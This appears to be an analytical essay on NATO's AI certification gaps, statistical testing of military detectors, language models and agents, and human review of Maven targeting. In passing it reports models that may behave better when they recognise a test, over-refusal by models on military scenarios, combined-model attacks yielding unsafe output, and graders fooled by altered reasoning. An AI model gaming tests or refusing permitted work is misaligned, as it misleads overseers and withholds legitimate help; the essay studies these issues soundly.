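NATO's published wording on certification became softer. The ministers had asked for a certification standard in 2022. In the 2024 summary, NATO planned to develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" in TEVV and certification, and mentioned neither the board nor its standard. Its main goal for testing was to have "key elements" of an alliance-wide TEVV "landscape", but it did not list the elements or set a date. NATO also wrote that it first needed to better understand which testers, safety bodies and certification functions were available and how mature they were. In 2021 the members had relied on "established" certification procedures for the reliability of their AI, but in 2024 NATO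 was evidently still finding out how far such procedures existed.

In 2021 NATO members committed themselves to AI that would be "in accordance with" NATO's principles of responsible use. The Alliance Digital Strategy, adopted in January 2026 as the capstone document for NATO's digital governance, directs that the wide use of AI in NATO's digital services "shall be promoted and accelerated, with consideration for" those principles. The newer wording is weaker, because an official can consider a principle and then decide not to follow it. This may be loose drafting rather than a retreat, since the same strategy also refers to "adhering to" principles of responsible use, and the 2021 commitment still stands.

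NATO was much firmer about whether systems can connect. Under the digital strategy, national systems "shall comply" with agreed interoperability standards if they serve forces assigned to the alliance's top commander in Europe. The strategy is mostly advice to members, but it becomes mandatory for any country that joins the shared networks of a NATO-led operation. Read literally, that makes the AI clause mandatory too, but the clause only adds a duty to consider the principles.

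NATO will measure progress partly by the gains in operational effectiveness that it attributes to AI. None of the indicators it has named so far measures AI errors or the share of systems that have passed a reliability test, though it plans to define more indicators. The strategy also provides for a compliance mechanism and systematic checks on whether NATO bodies follow its digital rules. NATO did not mention an AI certification standard, although one would fit quite easily into these arrangements.

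Since then, a marketplace for counter-drone equipment has come closest to an enforceable test. The members announced it at Ankara as part of a wider drone programme, and NATO says it is meant to ensure that systems are "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible and available for purchase". If NATO turned away products that hadn't passed its tests, passing would be an enforceable requirement, at least for counter-drone equipment and for members who chose to buy there. The public description doesn't give the score a product needs to pass.

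### Reliability and governability, question by question

From these published texts, a project manager could answer only some of the questions that matter in practice.

| Question | Reliability | Governability |
|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | The application has an explicit, well-defined use, and is safe, secure and robust in that use | People can interact with it appropriately, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage it or switch it off |
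| To what threshold? | None published | None published; "appropriate" has no definition |
| Who must show it? | In NATO's own projects, the project owner, by self-assessment; in national forces, whoever the member chooses | The same |
| Who checks? | "NATO and/or national" certification procedures, with no named body for AI | No named body, and no mention of certification in the principle |
| By when? | Throughout the life cycle; NATO also assesses risks before its own deployments | At "various stages" of the life cycle; the same risk assessment applies |
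| What follows from failure? | Nothing published | People must be able to stop a misbehaving system; nothing published for a project that lacks this ability |

The missing threshold matters most when allies fight together. If two ministries buy the same launcher detector for the same purpose, one might accept it because it finds 80% of launchers, while the other rejects it because its minimum is 95%. Both would have applied the reliability principle in good faith. A coalition commander who hears that the first country's system "complies with NATO's principles" would therefore learn almost nothing about how often it will be wrong.

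One stated objective of NATO's Next Generation Targeting, a programme to combine members' data with the help of AI, is to cut the time between information and decision by more than 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*. NATO also says that people will keep authority over engagement decisions, but the article gives no figure for how long they will have to make each decision or how accurate the AI's suggestions must be. NATO may well have such figures internally. If it doesn't, the programme's managers will find it much easier to prove that targeting became faster than to prove that it stayed reliable.

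Governability is harder to define than reliability because systems differ so much in what it takes to stop them. An officer can stop using Maven by closing it, but it is harder to detect an unintended consequence, such as Maven starting to classify bakery vans as supply trucks after an update.

With a munition, by contrast, the crew may see that something has gone wrong but be unable to do anything about it, because the jamming that makes autonomy attractive also blocks any order to stop. Control would then have to come from a limit set before launch, such as a time limit or a boundary that the munition may not cross. The members wrote of "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation", when a system shows unintended behaviour. They didn't settle whether a limit set before launch is enough.

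A testable version of the principle might require the munition to end its mission within 60 seconds of crossing its boundary in at least 99 of 100 trials under jamming. These numbers are invented, and a ministry could argue for stricter ones. NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a report on meaningful human control in January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Such research could help officials choose the numbers, but a research report doesn't bind a project to them.

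The most serious omission is probably the lack of any consequence for failing a test. Without one, a commander may weigh the failure against other considerations and use the system anyway. Sometimes that would be the right decision. For example, a unit under nightly drone attack could sensibly use an air-defence system that had failed its fog trials, as long as the sky was clear. But somebody needs the authority to make that exception and must be accountable for it. NATO's published texts don't designate anyone, so the decision could fall to whoever is most eager to meet the delivery date.

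### How far the excuses go

The text is loose on national forces in large part because every government then in NATO had to agree to every line, including those with hardly any test ranges. A common threshold with an independent check might have committed smaller members to tests they couldn't run, and some governments would not let outsiders inspect their weapons. A vague text that every member accepts at least gives critics inside each ministry something to cite.

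The same governments have nevertheless agreed on hundreds of common standards, including for air defence and data formats, as Military Times noted, though these are easier to agree on and enforce. If two countries' data formats don't match, the connection visibly fails, whereas an unreliable target recogniser can connect properly and still misidentify targets for months without anyone noticing.

The need for consensus is a much weaker excuse for the gaps in the rules for NATO's own systems. The members would still have to agree unanimously, but they would be imposing rules on agencies that work for them, and no country would have to give others access to its own weapons. They have also already accepted the idea, since the board's terms require NATO bodies to ensure compliance with the standard once it is issued.

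Test results, and sometimes thresholds, are worth keeping secret. If an enemy learned that a detector had to work only against vehicles with less than half their surface covered, it would cover more of each vehicle with camouflage netting. But a process standard needn't contain any test data. The Pentagon published its original toolkit online, Breaking Defense reported, but NATO has not published the version it based on that toolkit. NATO has released public versions of other internal guidance, such as the version of its Data Quality Framework that it approved in August 2025.

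The pace of technical change may explain why the standard is late. The members wrote the principles before ChatGPT's release, and the board began work about two months after it. A draft written for image recognisers would have needed a good deal of rewriting to cover large language models. Fast change is also a reason to keep accuracy figures out of a strategy that ministers revise about every three years.

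However, NATO could put those figures in an annex and update it every few months, and the other blanks in the table have little to do with technology. A rule that someone outside the project must approve a system before it enters service would have worked for the image recognisers of 2021 and would work for today's language models. Lynch thinks NATO is "quite good at governance". For him, the question is whether it will apply the same rigour to AI before or after the technology outpaces its rules. He expects an answer within the next few years, but Maven has already been fully operational since June.

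## What testing can establish in a year

The Rapid Adoption Action Plan allows about 12 months for testing and integration. If a ministry has already set the threshold that NATO's published texts leave open, how much it can show in that time depends on the system. A language model that drafts plans is much harder to test than a detector that marks rocket launchers in drone pictures for an analyst to check. The detector is one of the easier kinds of military AI to test because every picture has a right answer.

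The United States has published unusually detailed instructions for such tests. The Department of Defense's (now the Department of War's) *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, in which testers try a system under realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. The guidebook acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change a model's output, its parameters have no plain meaning, and developers alter it often. Testers therefore have to try a sample of cases and argue that the results will hold for the rest.

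### From the task to a tested model

The testers begin by writing a specification that defines the task, the operating conditions and a pass mark. For the launcher detector, they might require it to find wheeled rocket launchers from a height of 300 to 1,000 metres in daylight, over farmland, forest and towns, each with and without snow, which makes six conditions. This step fails if the specification omits something soldiers will meet, such as fog, or if the pass mark measures the wrong thing. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, warned that technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, and advised programme offices to work out the measures early with testers and operators. The Pentagon's guidebook also brings testers in early, partly to avoid orders for systems that can't be tested.

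Under the Department of Defense manual, developers train the model on one set of images and tune it on a second. Developers and testers share a third set for checking the finished model. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which shares no images with the others and includes conditions the model has not seen. Without the fourth set, developers could adjust the model, even unintentionally, until it did well on the images meant to test it.

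Pictures of enemy equipment are scarce. A project funded by the European Defence Fund filmed Soviet-designed tanks, howitzers and other vehicles at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used 3,316 frames from these films to test detectors trained only on civilian pictures. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. A perfect detector would score 100%, and the best one scored 29.3%. On pictures from the air, the best score was 27.1%, after extra training on civilian drone footage.

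The task was also easier than finding launchers, because the detectors only had to find vehicles and people, not tell a tank from a car. The scores slightly understate the detectors' performance, since some lost marks for drawing a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. But Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

Artificial images can fill part of the gap. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained vehicle detectors on AI-generated aerial images. The detectors' average precision in new regions was 4 to 23% higher than with training only on labelled images from the original region. Artificial images are riskier for testing than for training, because if the generator draws launchers wrongly, a detector can get a perfect score by finding launchers that don't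 look like real ones.

Real test data can also be wrong. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) rechecked a public collection of landmine photographs and found that one part had the labels of its two mine types swapped. Correcting the labels raised the average score of one family of detectors on that part from 10.1% to 35.0%, although the detectors' answers had not changed.

Testing the model itself is quick if the data is sound. The testers run it on the images and work out its recall (the share of launchers it finds) and its precision (the share of its flags that are right) for each condition. They also need the pass mark from the first step. Liezenga and colleagues write that what counts as "reasonable performance" in military use is an open question and depends heavily on the context.

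### How many trials are enough

Suppose the ministry wants to show that one serious error, such as reporting a school bus as a launcher, happens in fewer than 1% of trials. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a system with an error rate of 1% or more to have at most a 5% chance of passing, which is what "95% confidence" means here. If they allow no errors at all, they need

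*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1% takes 299 independent trials with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the error rate, so a target ten times stricter needs about ten times as many.

Testers need 299 trials in each of the six conditions, or 1,794 in total, to support the claim for each condition separately. Spreading 299 trials across all six would support a claim only about the average. A detector that made the error in 5% of trials over snowy towns and never anywhere else would have an average error rate of 0.8%. That would meet the target, but the detector would be unreliable for a unit stationed near snowy towns.

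If a crew can stage 20 independent trials a day, it can finish 1,794 trials in 90 days, within a year. With a target of 0.1%, it would need 17,970 trials across the six conditions, which would take nearly two and a half years.

A test that allows no errors can also fail good systems. A detector with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of passing in one condition but only a 17% chance of passing in all six. Testers can instead allow one error in 473 trials per condition, which gives the same confidence that the rate is below 1%. This raises the detector's chance of passing all six to 60%, but requires 2,838 trials in total.

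The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and pictures often aren't. Thirty frames from one second of video show the same vehicle in the same light, so they count as little more than one trial. The 3,316 frames in the European test came from 80 videos, only 13 of which were shot from the air, all at the same site in France. Even if each video counted as one independent trial and a detector made no errors in any of them, the 80 videos would show only that its error rate was below 3.7%, and the 13 from the air only that it was below 21%.

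The formula also assumes that the trials represent the conditions the system will meet in service, and an enemy will try to make that false. An error rate of 1% is an average, and an enemy who learns which camouflage causes most of the errors can push the real rate far higher. Testing therefore also requires people who try to defeat the system. Under the Pentagon's manual, tests of how well a system survives attack must include deceiving the model with misleading inputs and poisoning its data. Such attacks can reveal weaknesses, but even if they find none, testers can't infer an error rate, because the enemy may be more inventive than they are.

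### The detector inside a system, with a person

The model then goes into a larger system with a camera, a processor, a radio link and a screen. Engineers may have to compress the model to run on the drone's small processor, which can make it less accurate, so the Pentagon's testers must consider this loss. They should also test the whole system under jamming. The model may recognise a launcher correctly, but jammed satellite navigation may cause the drone to mark it a kilometre away on the map. This step produces an error rate for the whole chain from camera to map. This step fails when the test range's radio link is free of interference, or when each supplier tests its own part and nobody tests the parts together.

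*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a conference session in Seoul, argues that tests should treat the person using a system as part of it. It notes that armed forces often assume a person will correct the machine's errors, but generally don't test that assumption effectively. A person may also overrule the machine when it is right.

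In their example, an AI that is 95% reliable gives worse results in use than one that is 90% reliable, because its operators struggle to correct its errors. If operators caught one in ten of the first AI's errors and seven in ten of the second's, 4.5% of cases would still go wrong with the first and 3% with the second. A ministry that tested only the software would therefore buy the system that gives worse results in use.

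To measure this, testers can hide known errors in a realistic shift's work and compare analysts who have the detector with those who don't. The Pentagon's manual adds checks on whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it leaves the conditions it can handle, and react in time. Helmer and colleagues also mention eye tracking and asking operators about fatigue and overload, though they think testers will have to adapt such methods to systems that need continuous monitoring.

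Test participants are much harder to find than test images. Helmer and colleagues expect tens of participants at best for most systems. If 30 analysts each judge 10 cases, the testers have 300 results, just over the 299 they need. But results from the same analyst tend to be similar. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between them, the 300 results provide only as much information as about 107 independent ones, and even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below 2.8%. Simulated users can't yet replace real participants because, according to Helmer, nobody has a validated way to model people and AI working together. Testing with people most often fails because it comes late in development, when a confusing screen is expensive to change.

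Militaries have to rely more on tests of the machine when a weapon is autonomous than when a person operates it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their involvement.

### After the system enters service

A careful army would first give the detector to one or two units and keep the old method running alongside it. This trial produces the first evidence from real use, but it fails if staff record only what the detector flagged, because there is then no record of the launchers it missed.

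Conditions in use will differ from those in tests, and this can greatly reduce a system's performance. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 versions of detectors to find two types of landmine in photographs from Italy, then tested them on other photographs from Italy and on photographs from the United States. All 35 did worse on the American photographs. The detector with the highest score in Italy found 85% of the mines there but only 40% in the United States. Another, with a slightly lower score in Italy, fell only from 81% to 68%. A buyer who relied on the Italian test would have chosen the first detector and missed far more mines in the United States.

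The American photographs also differed in camera angle, distance, and the size and colour of the mines, so the move to another country doesn't explain the whole drop. RT-DETR, the family of detectors that did best in the European test on military vehicles, scored lowest on the American mine photographs, so the mine test doesn't show which type of detector an army should buy.

An army therefore has to monitor a detector in service. Nobody immediately knows the right answers during operations, so monitoring software often looks for changes in the incoming pictures, such as different colours or textures, and raises an alarm. Developers usually judge these monitors by how accurately they detect a change. As *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out, this overlooks how long they take. If a detector examines 500 vehicles a day and the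 alarm comes ten days after a change, analysts will have received 5,000 results of unknown quality. Under the Pentagon's manual, testers should enable timely detection of such changes and support ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. The programme manager must also set criteria in advance for when to retest.

Changes to the model are another reason to retest. If the developers release four versions in a year and the testers put each through the full 1,794 trials, the 7,176 trials will take 359 days at 20 a day. Retesting also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. A detector with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing in any one condition, but a 19% chance of passing that condition at least once in four attempts.

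Testers have several ways to reduce the work:

- **Recordings and simulation.** Testers can run a new version on thousands of stored pictures in an afternoon, or use simulated scenes to find its weakest conditions and then fly the real trials there. Stored pictures are of little use if the camera has changed, and simulated results count only as far as testers have shown that they match real ones.
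- **Earlier evidence.** If the previous version got through 200 relevant trials without an error, testers might count them at half weight. They would then need 199 new trials in that condition instead of 299. Choosing the weight is a matter of judgement, and a team in a hurry will tend to choose a high one.
- **Targeted retests.** Suppose each update is meant to improve only two of the six conditions. Testers could run 299 trials in each of those and 50 in each of the other four. Three such updates after a full first test bring the year's total to 4,188 trials.

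The last method is less safe for AI than for ordinary software. Engineers can often show that a change to ordinary code affects only one function, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere. Fifty trials without an error show only that the error rate is below 5.8%, so testers would miss many smaller declines in conditions the update was not meant to affect.

An army can learn a lot in a year about a detector with a modest performance target and a few updates, provided that the army has the pictures and a test range at the start.

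### Language models

The Pentagon excluded generative AI from its manual until test procedures for it mature, and left emerging issues in testing it to later releases of the guidebook. Generative AI is harder to test partly because many tasks have no single right answer. For example, two competent officers can write quite different plans for the same evacuation.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Scale AI and Data Machines, tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the step in which a military staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and checklists with a total of 1,257 points that a good analysis should contain or avoid. The models wrote analyses, and another model marked them against the checklists.

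The best model made 62% of the required points. Across the main test, models made 58% of the required points when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer a judgement that no document contained. At least 60% of the failures were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the model wrote only "willing regional partners". An officer who read only the analysis would find nothing wrong with that phrase. Every analysis also contained mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, about four on average.

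The test included no human-written analyses for comparison, because each takes a planning team a week or more, so it does not show that the models are worse than a human staff. Experts also did not fully agree on what is good. When four qualified planners independently marked 190 points, they split two against two on 26 of them. The 1,257 points come from only ten crises, so the results are too uncertain to rank models with similar scores.

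*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models respect the law of war, using 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Three language models scored the answers using checklists written by experts in military law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave lawful recommendations in 92% of the situations where a legal limit applied, and the worst, a small model that can run on a laptop, in 31%. When the researchers compressed that small model to a quarter of its size, its score fell to 7.5%, so a test of the full model would have been a poor guide to the compressed version that a soldier might carry.

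These results should be discounted somewhat, because three of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested also did the marking, and because companies have released stronger models since the tests in January and February 2026. Still, 92% is a long way from an error rate of 1%. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) also found critical gaps when it tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on American military law and ethics rules.

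Language models can also refuse a task, a problem that detectors don't have. In *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off every analysis that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one crisis and four out of five for another. In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios. A refusal may be the safest answer to an unlawful request, but a headquarters that depends on the software needs to know in advance whether it will work in a crisis.

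A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Testers have to repeat each task to see how much the answers vary, but the repeats don't count as new tasks. If they run 100 tasks ten times each, they learn a lot about those tasks but little about how the model would handle a new one.

Some models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave better there than in service. If so, even 2,995 trials without an error would show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test, and more trials of the same kind would not help. Models can infer a lot from context. Li and colleagues removed the names of countries from their scenarios, yet the three commercial models refused those linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, which suggests that they had identified it. Testers can make recognition harder by hiding test tasks among ordinary work and comparing the results with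 records from service. This is difficult for outside researchers because real planning documents are too sensitive to share, which is why the *MA-Bench* crises are fictional.

### Agents

An agent is a language model with tools and memory that carries out many steps towards a goal. A small error rate per step can become a large one for the whole task. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one wrong step ruins the result, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time. Real agents may do better, because they can notice and correct errors, or worse, because one error can cause the next.

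In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing test methods could support such a promise. It draws on 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and on interviews with about a dozen experts. For each method, it identifies what the method assumes about the system under test and whether an agent would break that assumption. It finds eight assumptions, in four groups, and concludes that agents weaken all of them.

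| What ordinary tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption | What testers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| They can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance | It chooses which sources to consult and which tools to use, and can gain new ones after approval | Approve it for one narrow role, judge every step as well as the result, and block forbidden actions automatically |
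| The system stays the same between tests and use | Its memory grows, its priorities shift, and small differences add up over many steps | Measure normal variation with repeated runs, and compare it regularly with a frozen copy of the tested version |
| Parts that work separately will work together | One agent's free text becomes another's instructions, so errors can spread | Test the whole group of agents, plant errors to see how far they travel, and reopen approval when an agent joins |
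| A person can supervise it | It may act too fast, and change too much, for a person to follow | Richard and colleagues left this for later research |

One example is an agent that reassigns units. It might move a maintenance unit between support areas, or it might move the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might try only the harmless one. Another example is an agent that tracks ships and passes its picture of the situation, including its own guesses, from one watch to the next. After a month its memory differs from the one that testers examined, but nothing prompts a retest because nobody has updated the software.

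Testing agents separately can also give false reassurance. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and no command system, but it shows that models that seem safe when tested separately can produce unsafe results together.

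An army may meet every procedural requirement and still have little reason to expect that an AI agent will behave in service as it did in the tests. A broad claim such as "the planning agent is reliable" therefore has too little support. It may be possible to support a narrower claim, for example that the agent drafts supply plans for one headquarters, cannot issue orders, and varies between runs within limits that the testers have measured.

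Richard and colleagues analysed methods for their paper and did not test any agents. They acknowledge that secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Many of the remedies they list come from recent papers and have not been tried in military command. One remedy is to have a language model grade an agent's record of its work. But in one study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised such a model's false positive rate by up to 90%, so an army would have to test the grading model before relying on it.

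The argument about memory and changing tools is hard to dispute, because it follows from what makes agents useful. Where testers cannot settle a question before an agent enters service, Richard and colleagues propose that the approval should expire under conditions set in advance and that a named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A year of testing would then lead to a provisional approval, and the army would have to keep paying testers for as long as it used the agent.

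## How far people control decisions that AI prepares

When critics doubt the reliability of AI that finds targets, armed forces usually reply that a person makes the final decision. The Maven Smart System is a good case for examining how much protection this gives, because NATO has bought it and the United States has used its own version in a large war.

### A target's path through Maven

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on public demonstrations, unpublished company documents and interviews to explain how the software works. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes an earlier version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed through a series of exercises. Together they give roughly this sequence, which soldiers call the kill chain:

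| Stage | What the software does | What a person sees and can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents | One map, on which the user can switch between sensors |
| Detection | Looks for objects of interest in the pictures | A yellow box around each possible target |
| Validation | Presents the label for checking | The picture and the label, which an analyst can accept or reject |
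| Selection | Helps users to filter and prioritise targets | A set of candidates, which staff can dismiss or reorder |
| Strike options | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons | A comparison by time to strike, distance and fuel |
| Order | Passes the request up the chain of command | The proposed strike, which a commander can approve or refuse |
| Damage assessment | Shows the site after the strike and stores the findings | New pictures, from which an analyst judges what the weapon hit |

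A person can stop a strike at any stage from validation to the order, but the people at the later stages may be further from the evidence. The analyst who validates a detection looks at the picture, while the commander may see only a symbol on a map and have to trust that somebody examined the picture properly. People also mostly react to what the software shows them. If the detector misses a launcher, the software does not mark it for anyone to check.

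Language models make checking harder. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said these models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. An analyst can check a box around a truck at a glance, but to check a pattern across thousands of detections, they would have to do much of the work that the model was meant to save.

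Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the developers had identified six points in their decision cycle where people were involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at a fourth the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. These figures come from reporting in 2023 and 2024, so people may well do less of the work now.

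### What the speed figures measure

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* reports a matching increase. NGA officials told Manson that computer vision had taken American forces from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models had then raised the figure to 5,000.

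The number of targets a force can strike in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has and how much it planned beforehand. Manson told Hendrix that the 1,000 strikes were not necessarily due to AI, but US Central Command, which ran the campaign, says AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

The other famous figure comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, where Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that the head of the NGA later said they had matched "and even exceed[ed]" that performance. He added that in a recent exercise another targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes.

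Neither account gives an error rate or explains how anyone compared the two cells. The corps worked with simulations and then fired live rounds at practice targets, whereas the cell in Iraq was fighting a war. The exercises are good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but since a firing range has no schools on it, they provide little evidence of how well 20 people would tell a barracks from a school.

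Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. That is one every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds per decision if 20 people share the work. A similar calculation for the Iran war, in an October 2026 article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, gave about 86 seconds per decision. This figure is 24 hours divided by 1,000 strikes, not a measured review time. Twenty people working in parallel could have spent almost 29 minutes on each target, and planners had chosen many of the targets before the first day.

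CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing "analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its reason is that people can validate the AI's labels. That shows that a check exists, but not how many errors it catches.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that analysts could spend much longer on each target and still finish sooner if software did most of the data collection. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In the exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. But a commander can also use the time saved to strike more targets, and in a war the pressure is mostly to do that. To find out whether judgement has suffered, someone would have to compare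 the share of approved targets that were wrong with and without Maven, and none of these accounts includes that figure.

### How many false alerts get past a reviewer

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 95% of the real targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 objects. That produces 95 true alerts and 99 false ones.

A careful reviewer who approves 98% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones will approve about 103 targets, of which 10 are wrong. If the reviewer is tired or rushed and approves half of the false alerts, about 50 of 143 approved targets are wrong. The table also shows the effect of changing other parts of the example.

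| Situation | Approved targets | Wrong approvals | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves 10% of false alerts | 103 | 10 | 10% |
| Reviewer approves 50% of false alerts | 143 | 50 | 35% |
| Reviewer approves every alert | 194 | 99 | 51% |
| Only 10 real targets; reviewer approves 10% of false alerts | 19 | 10 | 52% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1%; reviewer approves every false alert | 103 | 10 | 10% |

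Real targets become rarer as a campaign succeeds. If a force has destroyed 90 of the 100 launchers and keeps searching with the same detector and an equally careful reviewer, about half of the targets it then approves will be wrong.

In the last row, the detector raises a tenth as many false alarms, but the reviewer no longer rejects any of them. As in Helmer and colleagues' example, a better machine does not improve the results, because the person corrects fewer of its errors.

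One person needs 97 minutes to review the 194 alerts at 30 seconds each, or about 16 hours at five minutes each. To bring wrong approvals below 1% with the original detector, the reviewer would have to reject more than 99% of the false alerts, which is hard to do in 30 seconds with a grainy picture.

### What experiments say about reviewers

Psychologists were studying automation bias long before the current generation of AI, mostly with civilians at computers. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid monitored better. Those with it missed events it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

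Workload greatly affects how well people catch automation's errors. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system watched for faults. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers became much worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes. They noticed failures very well when watching for faults was their only task. An army that wants reviewers to catch errors should therefore be wary of also having them answer radios and manage drones.

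*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger experiment on national security decisions, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. It tested how people used advice from a human or an AI in an identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

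Explanations are of limited help in reducing overreliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people with a simulated AI adviser. Making people think before relying on the advice, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than just showing them an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants and found that explanations did help when they made checking the AI easier than doing the task unaided.

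For Maven, this suggests that a recent close-up photograph next to the yellow box would help more than a paragraph on why the model classified the object as a launcher. It also suggests that some analysts should label a picture before they see the machine's label, although this would slow the work somewhat. But people in these experiments weren't under fire and could not kill anyone by mistake. Those differences could make a soldier more careful or more hurried, so the experiments don't show whether an analyst using Maven would approve 10% or 50% of false alerts.

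### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, but American intelligence still classified the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

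The Pentagon began a full inquiry in March and has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, officials planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public account of the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

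They described a series of small failures. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Planners entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes instead of hours. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

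Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that AI decided on the strike by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, says people keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

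A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had failed to update its intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective, The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reported. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The reported findings concern intelligence and verification and do not attribute a role to AI.

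The case for blaming AI rests on unnamed officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry. They describe people trusting a system to do a check that it apparently did not do. The original error was in a database record that had been wrong for years. The military could therefore have struck the same building using a slower process without Maven, although staff would have had more time to look at a recent photograph.

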